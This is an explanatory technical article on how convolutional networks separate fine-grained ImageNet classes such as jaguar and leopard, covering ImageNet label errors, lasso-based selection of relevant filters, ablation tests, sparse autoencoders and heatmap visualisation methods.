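# Which features a convolutional network uses to tell apart fine-grained ImageNet classes

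## ImageNet's cat and bird classes and the cues that could separate them

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one class from a fixed list. A convolutional neural network is a classifier that learns this task from labelled examples rather than hand-written rules. Suppose such a network correctly classifies a photograph of a spotted cat on a riverbank as "jaguar". We can't tell from the label alone whether the network used the markings on the flank, the heavy head, the yellow-brown coat, or the water and foliage behind the animal.

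The question is hardest for fine-grained classes, which differ from their nearest rivals only in detail. Very few cat-like features separate a jaguar from a leopard, though almost any would separate it from a teapot. A network that relies on a riverbank in the background to recognize jaguars is likely to mistake a leopard at a waterhole for one.

### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The network passes the grid through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new values from the previous layer's output. A convolutional layer does this with filters, which are small blocks of learned weights, say three by three. The network places a filter over one spot of the grid, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero.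 It repeats this across the whole grid. The result is the filter's channel, or activation map, a new grid with high values wherever the image contains the pattern that the weights match.

Filters in later layers take the maps of earlier filters as input, so they can respond to combinations of patterns, and they also cover more of the photograph. The receptive field of a unit (one position in an activation map) is the region of the input image that can affect its value. With three-by-three filters that move one pixel at a time, the receptive field is three pixels wide in the first layer, five in the second and seven in the third. It grows much faster once the network skips positions or shrinks its maps between layers, as nearly all networks do. An early-layer unit whose receptive field is only as wide as one spot on a jaguar's coat cannot respond to the outline of the jaguar. A unit with a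 very wide receptive field may still respond to a small patch of fur within it.

Fully connected layers come near the end of the network. Each unit takes in every value from the layer before, so its receptive field is normally the entire image, and the layer's outputs no longer form a map. The last of these layers has one unit per class, which outputs that class's score. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

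The last layer is simple enough to write out. Let h be the list of values that reaches it, and let w(c) and b(c) be the weights and the constant that it holds for class c. Then:

score(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

score(jaguar) − score(leopard) = [w(jaguar) − w(leopard)] · h + [b(jaguar) − b(leopard)]

Any value in h that has the same weight for both classes drops out of the second line. A value that stands for "cat's face" might add a lot to the jaguar score without affecting the choice of jaguar over leopard. An explanation of why the network answered jaguar therefore has to specify the rival class.

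Much of the evidence on cat classes comes from VGG-F, a fairly small network. In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) count 21 layers in it: 15 convolutional, five fully connected and the softmax. This count includes simple steps between the learned layers, such as pooling, so far fewer layers have their own weights.

### Thirteen cats and several dozen birds

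ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Nearly everyone uses the subset ILSVRC12, also called ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, each with roughly 1,300 training images and 50 validation images. The organisers never published the test set's labels, so researchers measure accuracy on the validation images.

Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 398 are animals, and 13 of those are cats. Five are domestic (tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian cat) and eight are wild (cougar, lynx, leopard, snow leopard, jaguar, lion, tiger and cheetah). Oramas and colleagues made a dataset of 17,550 images from the cat classes and trained VGG-F further on it. Features that separate cats from trucks don't help a network choose among 13 cats, so this subset is a good place to look for fine detail.

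ImageNet has 57 classes of wild birds. Twenty-five refer to a single species, such as the bald eagle or the goldfinch, and the other 32 to a group of species, such as jay, crane, kite and macaw. The classes include robin and magpie, which both appear in the Oramas study. Some pairs of bird classes test fine-grained recognition better than others. An American robin has a brick-red breast and a magpie is mostly black and white, so colour alone helps a lot in telling them apart. It helps less with a crane and an egret.

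### How a zoologist separates the big cats

An identification key from Panthera, a wild cat conservation organisation, distinguishes species almost entirely by their coats. It identifies tigers by their stripes and cheetahs by their solid spots. Jaguars and leopards both have spots that form hollow rings, called rosettes, and the key tells them apart by whether there are further spots inside the rosettes, as there are in jaguars.

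The fuller descriptions in Panthera's *Match the Spots!* show how much depends on that last step. A leopard's rosette is a cluster of small black spots around a centre slightly darker than the rest of the coat, normally with no spot in it. A jaguar's is larger and more block-like, with a darker brown interior that usually contains some small black spots, but UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, puts the number at zero to three. It also describes the spots on a jaguar's head and shoulders as small and solid, with rosettes only on the back and flanks, so a photograph of the face leaves out the rosettes, which are the best evidence. Panthera's *Wild about wild cats?* quotes the view that even experts can need quite some time to tell the two species apart, depending on what the photograph shows.

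Body shape can also help tell spotted cats apart. The Cat Specialist Group's *Jaguar* page describes a stocky animal with an unusually large head, relatively short legs and a relatively short tail, often found near water. Duke University's *Big Cats With Spots* separates a cheetah from a leopard by body shape alone, in pictures where the spots can't be seen. It also points to the cheetah's "tear marks", the black lines on its face.

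A zoologist's identification key may also fail on ImageNet because ImageNet's classes differ from the species the key covers. The Cat Specialist Group calls the tiger the only cat species with stripes. That rule helps distinguish tigers from other wild cats, but ImageNet also includes two classes of house cat that often have stripes.

### The cues open to a network

A network need not follow anybody's key. It can use whatever in the training images goes together with the label, and for cats and birds the candidates are these:

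- Texture: a repeating surface pattern, such as spots or stripes, that stays recognisable in a small patch.
- Colour: the hues of the animal, or of the scene, regardless of how they are arranged.
- Local shape: the contours of parts, such as the curve of an ear or a beak.
- Global shape: the outline and layout of the whole animal, which is what separates the cheetah from the leopard when the spots are invisible.
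- Parts: the head, tail, legs or wings as units, each of which brings its own texture, colour and contour. The cheetah's face with its tear marks is a part in this sense.
- Viewpoint: the side from which the camera caught the animal. It can be a cue in its own right if photographers tend to take one class from the front and another in profile, and it also determines which of the other cues are visible.
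- Background: everything in the image that is not the animal.

A core feature is part of the object itself, such as a jaguar's rosettes, while a spurious feature, such as river water, only tends to occur with the object. Spurious features can still raise accuracy on ordinary test images, since jaguars, for example, do live near water.

These cues overlap, and whether a feature counts as texture or shape can depend on scale. A rosette is part of the texture when a whole flank of them fills the image, but in a close-up it is a contour with its own shape. In a small or distant picture, the dots inside the rosette may not be visible, and they are the only feature in Panthera's key that separates jaguars from leopards. Colour and pattern can vary separately even in nature. *How the Leopard Hides Its Spots*, a genetic study of black leopards, reports that their rosettes remain visible as darker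 marks on a nearly black coat. To find out whether a network uses colour or pattern, experimenters have to separate the two artificially.

Background is an especially suspect cue because the photographs are far from a random sample of animal life. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, checked the wild-animal classes with expert ecologists and found people in 61.6% of the validation images across five fish classes (tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar), often holding up a catch. People appear in only 1.0% of the bird images, but many of the cranes and macaws seem to live in zoos or as pets, so a network trained on such images could learn to use fences as a cue.

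### What the labels are worth

All of this assumes that images labeled "jaguar" show jaguars. The same assumption is badly wrong for some other classes, and "tiger cat" may be the most instructive example.

The trouble starts with how ImageNet was built. Its class definitions come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), automated tools collected candidate images from the web for each definition, and paid online workers then checked whether the named object was present. The workers were not offered alternative labels, so one who saw a striped animal under the heading "tiger cat" had little reason to object.

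WordNet defines this class as "a cat having a striped coat", and it defines "tabby" as a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black. A striped grey house cat fits both. To make matters worse, "tiger cat" is also an everyday name for small wild cats of Central and South America, and Kisel and colleagues found such animals in the class too, along with a good number of actual tigers. To estimate the proportions they ran OpenCLIP, an open-source model that matches images to class names, on the training images of three classes:

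| OpenCLIP's answer | Images labelled "tabby" | Images labelled "tiger cat" | Images labelled "tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 76.4% | 57.2% | 0.1% |
| Tiger cat | 8.5% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Tiger | 0% | 23.8% | 99.2% |
| Another class | 15.1% | 12.1% | 0.7% |

These figures come from a model's predictions, not expert counts. An ambiguous name like "tiger cat" is likely to cause errors in a model that works from names, so the 6.9% is hard to interpret. The 23.8% seems more reliable. OpenCLIP's predictions match the label on nearly every image in the tiger class, and it almost never classifies a tabby as a tiger. Kisel and colleagues also trust the figure as an estimate of the share of tigers.

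If a filter tied to "tiger cat" responds to orange fur with black stripes, the network may have correctly learned the class as the training images present it. When the network answers "tiger" for a tiger labeled "tiger cat", the answer counts as an error on the benchmark.

Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 annotators with at least graduate-level training in the relevant group of animals to check all 13,450 validation images in ImageNet's 269 wild-animal classes. The annotators judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. The error rate was highest for reptiles, at 27%, and lowest for birds, at 7%. Ties between annotators went in favour of the existing label, so the true rates are, if anything, a little higher.

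Error rates vary widely around the bird average. About 65% of the bird classes have error rates below 5%, but 90% of the "goldfinch" images are wrong, mostly because they show the American goldfinch instead of the European species the class refers to. Of the "crane" images, 22% show herons and egrets, including a species of egret that has its own ImageNet class. The "jay" images are all labeled correctly, but 62% of them show blue jays, one of 49 jay species, so a feature for "jay" might just detect blue plumage.

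No expert count establishes how many of ImageNet's cat images are mislabelled. Luccioni and Rolnick left out domestic animals, so their figures do not cover tabby or tiger cat, and they give no separate rate for the wild cats. No wild cat is among their ten worst classes, but the tenth has an error rate of 60%, so the rates for wild cats could still be as high as that. Labels for other mammals show how often untrained labellers can confuse similar species. An expert who relabelled validation images for Kisel and colleagues found 68% of the "mink" labels correct, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret". Most of the supposed black-footed ferrets are domestic ferrets. Luccioni and Rolnick had also found this, mostly in photographs taken inside people's houses, so the mislabelled images often show the wrong background as well as the wrong animal.

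Relabelling does not fully solve the problem either. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier attempts to correct the validation set and found that more than one study had reviewed about 57% of the images. The reviewers agreed on the label for only 33% of the full set.

### Present, predictive, or decisive

The claim that the network "uses" rosettes to identify a jaguar could mean at least three different things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

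The weakest claim is that the feature is *present*, meaning that some filter in the network responds to rosettes. One can support this by collecting the image patches to which the filter responds most strongly and looking at what they have in common. Oramas and colleagues average such patches pixel by pixel, and in the resulting average images they recognise fur patterns for the jaguar, leopard and tiger, among other things.

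A stronger claim is that the feature *predicts* the class, meaning that knowing only the filter's response improves a guess at the label. A common measure of this is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class gets a higher value than a randomly chosen image of another class. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Oramas and colleagues report it for predictions from the sets of features they select.

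The third claim is that the network's decision *depends* on the feature. Testing this requires an intervention such as ablation, in which the experimenter sets the filter's output to zero and measures how much worse the network performs. Oramas and colleagues also ran this test, and accuracy fell further when they removed their selected features than when they removed random ones.

A filter can predict a class even if the network does not use it to score that class. A filter for green foliage may predict "jaguar" because many jaguars stand in front of leaves, even if the later layers give its output no weight in the jaguar score. The network can also depend on a filter that does not help tell the classes apart. For example, removing a filter that responds equally to every cat could upset the scores of all 13 classes. If two filters respond to rosettes, removing one may have little effect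 because the other still detects them, so a null result does not show that the network does not use the removed filter.

A clean ablation result shows the effect of removing a filter, but the label "rosette" is a person's interpretation of some pictures. If the filter also responds to dappled leaves, removing it takes away both responses. Testing whether the network relies on the rosettes themselves requires altering them in the image and measuring how far performance on the class falls. Here, "reliance" on a cue means the size of that drop.

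Oramas and colleagues use *interpretation* for understanding what a trained model has learned, and *explanation* for justifying a particular decision. An average image helps with interpretation because it summarizes a feature over many photographs. A heatmap helps with explanation because it marks the pixels in one photograph that drove a feature or a prediction. Neither can replace the other, since a network may have a filter that detects rosettes very well and still rely on the water to label the cat on the riverbank, for instance because the cat is facing the camera and its flanks are out of view.

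## Choosing the internal features that matter for a class

VGG-F has thousands of filters, counting the units of its fully connected layers, which is too many for anyone to study them all to find the few that matter for jaguars. Some researchers have inspected visualisations filter by filter, but Oramas and colleagues object that this is exhausting in deep networks and that the inspectors' own expectations bias what they find. Other researchers have compared each filter's activation maps with images in which people had outlined concepts pixel by pixel. This method finds only concepts that someone has annotated, which are unlikely to include one as specific as "ring with a dot inside".

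Oramas and colleagues instead use ImageNet's existing class labels. They choose features by regression, looking for the few internal responses whose weighted sum best predicts whether a photograph has a given label, such as "jaguar".

### From activation maps to a list of features

The method first runs one training image through the network and reduces each channel to its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the channel's squared values. The norm measures how strongly the filter responded over the whole image, but not where it responded.

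Layers have different numbers of channels, so the method divides each norm by the sum of the norms in its layer (L1 normalisation). The result is the filter's share of its layer's total response. This share can rise because the filter responded more strongly or because the other filters in the layer responded less.

Oramas and colleagues describe an image by joining the shares from the network's layers end to end into one long list, x. They leave out the layers directly tied to the classes, which in VGG-F are the last two.

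They do this for all N training images and put the lists side by side as the columns of a matrix X. A second matrix, L, has a row for each class and a column for each image, with a 1 where the image carries that class's label and a 0 elsewhere. The unknown is W, which has one column of weights, w_j, for each class j. The method then solves the μ-lasso problem:

minimise ||XᵀW − Lᵀ||² over W, subject to ||w_j||₁ ≤ μ for every class j

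The first expression is the sum of squared differences between the predicted and real labels. The constraint caps the sum of the absolute weights for each class at μ. Each class has its own column of weights and its own cap, so the problem amounts to a separate regression for each class.

The cap keeps the list short. Weight given to one feature is unavailable to others, so only the features that reduce the error most per unit of weight receive any, and the rest have a weight of exactly zero. Each non-zero entry of w_j identifies a layer and a filter within it, and these layer-filter pairs are the relevant features of class j.

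For a new photograph, the network predicts a class j. The method multiplies w_j by the photograph's own x, entry by entry (w_j∘x), and picks the features with the largest products. It then draws a heatmap for each.

### An example with four filters

This example uses an invented network with two layers. The first has a filter for outlines and one for dark spots, and the second has a filter for rosettes and one for leaves. The only class of interest is "jaguar", and the training set is two images of jaguars and one of a leopard.

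For the first jaguar photograph, the outline channel holds the values 3, 4, 0 and 0, so its L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The spot channel holds 5, 10, 10 and 0, so its norm is 15. Dividing both norms by their sum, 20, gives shares of 0.25 and 0.75. If the norms in the second layer are 8 for rosettes and 2 for leaves, their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the other two photographs give the values below.

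| Photograph | Outlines | Spots | Rosettes | Leaves | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Jaguar 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Leopard | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With μ = 1, the best solution gives the rosette filter a weight of 1 and everything else 0. The predictions are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and the squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. Putting the same weight on spots would give an error of 0.875, mostly because the leopard has as large a share of spots as the first jaguar.

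With μ = 1.5, the best weights are about 1.23 for rosettes and 0.27 for outlines, and the error falls to about 0.02. Rosettes alone predict the second jaguar rather poorly, and outlines happen to take up a larger share of that photograph, so a little weight on them improves the fit. Outlines now count as a relevant feature for "jaguar", although the leopard has them too.

The ranking can also change from one photograph to the next. For the first jaguar, w_j∘x is about 0.99 for rosettes and 0.07 for outlines. If a new jaguar faces the camera, rosettes might have a share of only 0.1 and outlines 0.6. The products would then be 0.12 for rosettes and 0.16 for outlines, so the method would show outlines first.

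### What raising μ does

At μ = 0 every weight is zero. As μ rises, more features generally get nonzero weights and the fit to the labels improves, as in the example. Once μ is large enough that the weights from an unconstrained regression satisfy the cap, the method no longer selects among features, and raising μ further has no effect.

μ limits the total weight and not the number of features. It also limits the size of the predictions, which can't exceed μ times the largest entry of x. A filter with a share of 0.01 and a weight of 10 adds only 0.1 to a prediction that should be 1. This matters less than it may seem, because Oramas and colleagues judge the fit by the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how the images rank. They computed the mean area over all classes for a range of μ values and found that a small μ, and so a small number of features, was already enough to predict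 the classes well.

### Removing the chosen filters

A good fit shows only that the features predict the labels, so Oramas and colleagues also ablated the features, starting with the most relevant, and tracked mean classification accuracy as they removed more.

They did this with features chosen from the whole network, with features chosen from the convolutional layers only, and with random features. The random set had as many features as the whole-network set, and they averaged its results over ten draws. The numbers of relevant features were:

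| Dataset | μ | Whole network | Convolutional layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 46 | 28 |
| ImageNet cats | 10 | 92 | 101 |
| Full ImageNet | 5 | 9,985 | 7,760 |

The whole-network figures average about seven features per class for the cats and ten for full ImageNet. The totals presumably count a filter once for each class it matters for, since VGG-F has far fewer than 7,760 convolutional filters.

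Accuracy fell as the chosen features were removed, while removing random ones made very little difference. Oramas and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't state the size of the drops in their text. Removing the whole-network set lowered accuracy more than removing the convolutional set, and for the cats it did so with fewer features. They saw the same two patterns in a version of VGG-F trained to identify which of 12 cities a fashion photograph came from, for which the method selected 120 features.

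They conclude that the fully connected layers hold important information that a search of the convolutional layers alone would miss. On full ImageNet, most of the selected features come from fully connected layers. But these layers are closer to the output, so the network has fewer steps left to make up for a missing unit, and the larger drop may partly reflect the units' position.

The comparison with random features is also a weak test, because the random set matches the chosen set only in number and may include many filters that hardly respond to cats. Random filters from the same layers, with similar average responses, would make a stricter test.

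For fine-grained classes, the most important result is the change in accuracy on each class, which mean accuracy hides. If a network could no longer recognise any jaguars, its mean accuracy would fall by at most 7.7 percentage points over 13 cat classes of equal size, and by at most 0.1 over 1,000 classes. A given drop could come from large losses in a few classes or small losses in all of them. To show that the network needs its jaguar features to recognise jaguars, one would have to remove only those features and report the accuracy on jaguars and leopards separately.

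### Predictive features that the network may not use

The regression can't show whether the network uses a feature, because L contains the labels people assigned, not the network's predictions. Replacing the weights of VGG-F's final layer with random numbers would turn its predictions into nonsense, but the method would still select the same features, because neither X nor L depends on those weights.

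A well-trained network's predictions usually differ little from the labels. The difference is larger where labels are unreliable, as with "tiger cat", where mislabelled tigers push the regression towards filters for tigers. Fitting the regression to the network's own predictions would remove this problem, but it would still only measure correlation, so a filter for leaves could be selected even if the network does not use it.

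The choice of dataset also affects which features the method selects. On full ImageNet, the regression for "jaguar" separates about 1,300 jaguars from about 1.3 million other images, of which only one in a thousand is a leopard. A filter that responds to any big cat reduces the error a great deal, and one that separates jaguars from leopards reduces it only a little further. Among the 13 cat classes, about one in twelve of the other images is a leopard, so separating the two species reduces the error much more. The cat dataset is therefore far better for finding out what separates jaguars from leopards.

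Even there, the list can leave out filters that matter. If two channels always give the same values, any split of the weight between them fits equally well and uses the same amount of the cap. The method may then keep one and drop the other, although both are equally relevant. Near-copies may well be common in VGG-F, since steps such as pooling pass on slightly altered versions of the same channels.

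There is some evidence that such substitutions happen. *Deep Model Interpretation with Limited Data* (2024) applied the same selection method to three larger convolutional networks, VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet50, using either the full data or a small subset chosen to represent it. Some of the selected units differed between the two runs, but those units still responded to patterns that fit the class. This finding relies on people's interpretation of activation maps and doesn't establish that the units were interchangeable, but it suggests that a filter's absence from the list is weak evidence that the filter is irrelevant.

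### Reading the weights of the last layer

A simpler approach is to skip the regression and use the network's own weights. Many newer networks average each channel of the last convolutional layer (global average pooling) and compute the class scores directly from these averages. If h_k is the average of channel k and w_k(c) is its weight for class c, the channel adds exactly w_k(c) · h_k to that class's score.

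In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) ranked the units for each class by the weight alone. They altered AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, to use this kind of pooling, and its top units for the Lakeland terrier responded to dog faces and body fur. In a network trained on scenes, the top units for "living room" responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces.

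A large weight matters little if the unit rarely responds to the class. A better score multiplies the weight by the unit's mean activation over the images of the class. The dataset Salient ImageNet builds on this score, and a related method, neural PCA, finds directions in the products instead of single units. For explaining a network's decisions, the score has a clear advantage over the μ-lasso, because scrambling the final weights would change the ranking of units along with the network's answers.

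Ranking units by mean activation times class weight still doesn't take a rival class into account. Suppose a unit for cats' faces has a mean activation of 2 on jaguar images, with weights of 1.5 for jaguar and 1.4 for leopard. A rosette unit has a mean activation of 0.5, with weights of 1.0 for jaguar and 0.2 for leopard. The face unit ranks first because it adds 3.0 to the jaguar score, while the rosette unit adds 0.5. But the face unit adds only 0.2 to jaguar's lead over leopard, while the rosette unit adds 0.4. Multiplying mean activation by the difference between the two weights would correctly rank the rosette unit first for telling jaguars from leopards.

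Using the difference between two classes' weights also avoids a technical problem. Adding the same number to a unit's weight for every class raises all the scores equally, so it doesn't change the network's predictions. It can still change the unit's rank for a single class, but it leaves the difference unchanged.

The main limitation is that the products describe only the last step, not which earlier filters produced h_k. VGG-F also has no averaging step, so its last hidden units don't correspond to separate maps. Finally, the score treats each unit as a single feature, though a unit may respond to several unrelated things.

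### Splitting mixed units with sparse autoencoders

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated patterns. If one unit responds both to rosettes and to car grilles, its place in a ranking for "jaguar" is hard to interpret, however good the ranking method is. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It is a small additional network, trained on the activations of the network under study. For an activation vector a, it computes

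z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list z is much longer than a, and training pushes the reconstruction â to match a while keeping most of z at or near zero. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the hope is that it stands for one thing.

People seem to find autoencoder features easier to interpret than ordinary units. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters judged 640 pictures per layer without knowing which kind each picture showed. They rated the autoencoder features more interpretable in every layer, and so did 16 people from outside the field. The test used vision transformers, which the paper describes as more polysemantic than convolutional networks, so the gain could be smaller for a convolutional network like VGG-F.

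Work on ImageNet convolutional networks is more preliminary. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studied InceptionV1, an older ImageNet network whose layers contain parallel branches. It reports progress in understanding how the branches specialise and gives examples of features spread over more than one layer, but says an overall picture of the network is still missing.

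Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained autoencoders on the final outputs of a ResNet and of two models with broader training, CLIP and DINOv2, then trained a linear classifier on the autoencoder features. For the ResNet, ImageNet accuracy was 78.28% with these features and 80.14% with the original outputs. For CLIP it rose from 79.67% to 81.85%, and for DINOv2 from 83.23% to 83.84%. Olson and colleagues suspect that the ResNet did worse because it was trained only on ImageNet. The ResNet's loss is under two points, but it is a concern for fine-grained classes because an imperfect reconstruction might lose the small details that distinguish them.

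A feature that is easy to interpret isn't necessarily important to the network. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) require explanations to be testable in controlled experiments as well as understandable to people. A study of aircraft types ran such experiments on a convolutional network.

### Landing gear, windows and struts

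*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) uses ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and further trained on 70 families of aircraft. Many of these families differ only in details, as the spotted cats do. The network reached 92.2% accuracy on the test images.

The network's last feature stage divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each position with 768 numbers. Sharma trained an autoencoder to turn those 768 numbers into 8,192 features, and the reconstruction kept 99.78% of the variance. For each feature, he collected the 50 patches with the strongest responses. He then chose eight features that were visually interpretable and covered a range of cues. One responded mainly to the struts between a biplane's wings, and another to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737. None of the eight responded to only one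 cue. The landing-gear feature, for example, also responded to engines.

Sharma then tested the eight features in two ways. First, he blurred the part of the image where a feature responded most strongly, either a single patch or the 3 × 3 block around it, and compared this with blurring a random part of the same image. Second, he left the image unchanged and set the feature to zero inside the network, at one position or everywhere, and compared this with doing the same to a random feature. The table gives the average drop in the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes.

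| Intervention | Margin drop, chosen | Margin drop, random | Predictions changed, chosen | Predictions changed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.623 | 0.110 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block | 4.909 | 1.106 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Suppress feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress feature everywhere | 0.113 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

Blurring and suppression have very different effects. A margin drop of 4.909 cuts the odds of the correct class against the strongest competing class more than a hundredfold, while a drop of 0.113 cuts them by about a tenth. Poor reconstruction doesn't explain the gap, because Sharma measured the suppression results against activations that had passed through the autoencoder with no features suppressed.

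One feature responds mainly to flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing that cover the flap mechanism. Blurring the block around its strongest response changed 54% of the predictions. Suppressing the feature everywhere changed none of them and left the average margin unchanged to three decimal places. The predictions therefore depended on something in that part of the image, but not on this feature.

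The 50 images that activated the landing-gear feature most strongly likewise all showed Boeing 737s, but removing the feature did not change how the network classified any of them. A method like the μ-lasso might well select this feature anyway, because it looks like an excellent predictor of the class.

The blurring results call for caution as well. A 3 × 3 block covers nearly a fifth of the grid, so blurring it also removes details that other features detect. Some of the random blocks may have landed on sky or tarmac, which would make the chosen regions look more important than they are. Eight hand-picked features in one network, tested only on the images where they respond most strongly, also can't represent all 8,192.

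Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for a class is spread over many features and positions, so suppressing one feature may understate the importance of the cue it belongs to. This would also fit the results on cats. Accuracy fell when Oramas and colleagues removed their filters cumulatively, but no prediction changed when Sharma removed one feature at a time. Sharma proposes suppressing groups of related features together. For the jaguar, this would mean finding every filter that responds to rosettes, including any near-copies that the lasso dropped.

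## Turning a feature into a picture

For "jaguar", the μ-lasso returns a list of layer and filter numbers, which a reader can't interpret without pictures. A feature can be shown as an average image, a heatmap or a new image synthesised to activate it. The choice of picture matters for fine-grained classes because every kind leaves out some cues. For example, an enlarged activation map has no colour, so it can't show whether a filter responds to a jaguar's yellow-brown coat.

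### Averaging a hundred patches

Oramas and colleagues start with the photographs in which a feature responds most strongly. In each one, they find where the activation map peaks and crop the photograph to that unit's receptive field. They then average the top 100 crops pixel by pixel, separately for red, green and blue.

The size of the crop depends on the layer. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) describes VGG-F under the name CNN-F. Its first layer has 11×11 filters, so a first-layer crop is 11 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide, and has room for an edge, a spot or a patch of colour. The receptive field is about 50 pixels wide in the second convolutional layer and 150 to 165 in the fifth, depending on the size of the pooling windows, so a fifth-layer crop can hold a whole face.

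A unit in a fully connected layer takes in the entire image, so its average image is made from 100 whole photographs rather than crops. Most of the features selected for the full ImageNet model are units in these layers. Their average images can show the animal's pose and the background colour, which the small crops from early layers can't.

Averaging the patches preserves only the details that line up across them. Suppose dark spots cover 40% of a coat and fall in different places in every patch. At any pixel, about 40 of the 100 patches are dark and 60 are light, so the coat averages to a nearly even brown. Brightness typically varies from pixel to pixel by √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5% of the original contrast between spot and coat. A dark nose in the same place in 80 of the patches keeps roughly 80% of its contrast.

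Cropping around the peak aligns the patches on whatever activates the filter. If a filter responds to rosettes, each crop should have one near its centre, even if the neighbouring rosettes blur together in the average. A fully connected unit has no peak position to crop around, so its photographs align only to the extent that photographers tend to frame the animal the same way. Its average is therefore likely to show rough outline and colour better than markings. Even the outline can disappear if half the cats face left and half face right.

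Backgrounds need the most caution. An average of whole photographs shows everything they have in common, whether or not the unit responds to it. If most of the 100 photographs show a jaguar in front of foliage, the average will be green around the edges even if the unit responds only to the coat. Oramas and colleagues also appear to choose the patches separately for each class. If so, an average image for "jaguar" contains only jaguars, and it would look the same if the filter responded just as strongly to leopards.

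### Enlarging the activation map

The simplest heatmap for one photograph is the activation map itself, stretched to the size of the image. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-F, the map is a grid of about 13 × 13 values. When it is stretched over 224 × 224 pixels, each value covers a square about 17 pixels wide, which is usually much larger than the dots inside a jaguar's rosette.

Stretching the map also understates the uncertainty about location. A high value in the fifth convolutional layer means only that the pattern lies somewhere within a receptive field of 150 pixels or more. Oramas and colleagues point out that these rough maps make the network seem to respond to a larger region than it does. They suggest that this may be why earlier researchers who inspected activations by hand thought the network responded to meaningful parts. A filter that responds to the edge of an ear could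 easily be mistaken for an "ear" or even a "head" detector.

A common variant, the class activation map, combines all the maps of the last convolutional layer. It multiplies each map by that channel's weight for the class and adds the results:

M(x, y) = w₁(c) · f₁(x, y) + w₂(c) · f₂(x, y) + …

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the maps and c is the class. This works only in networks with global average pooling, so not in VGG-F. For a fine-grained pair, the difference between the two classes' weights could again take the place of the weights for one class.

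*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) describes heatmaps built from activations as easy to interpret but generally unsuitable for showing fine detail or colour. These heatmaps also aren't available for fully connected units, because each unit outputs a single number.

### Sending the activation back to the pixels

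Backward methods trace a feature's activation back through the network to the pixels that produced it. They give finer pictures and work for any layer.

Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with deconvolution. They first run the photograph forward through the network. Wherever a pooling step keeps only the largest value in a small block, they record its position, which they call a switch. They then set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one of interest and work backwards, repeating three steps for each layer:

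1. Unpool: put each value back at the position recorded by the switch.
2. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
3. Filter: apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The result resembles a small piece of the photograph, in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, one fifth-layer filter responded to nine patches that seemed to have little in common. Deconvolution showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects. The network's second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and the third to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer features included dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth layer responded to whole objects in different poses.

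Ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can also produce a heatmap. It computes the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel, which is how much the activation would change if the pixel changed slightly. It differs from deconvolution mainly in how the backward signal passes through a ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, while deconvolution blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward value.

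Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules and called the result guided backpropagation. The signal passes only if both it and the forward value are positive. With invented numbers for four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value before the ReLU | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Signal arriving from above | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
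| Passed on by backpropagation | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed on by deconvolution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was active and lowered the activation under study. Guided backpropagation drops this unit, so the heatmap shows only what raises the activation. This could hide details that distinguish similar classes. If a filter responds to leopard rosettes and a central dot suppresses that response, the dot may well be missing from the heatmap.

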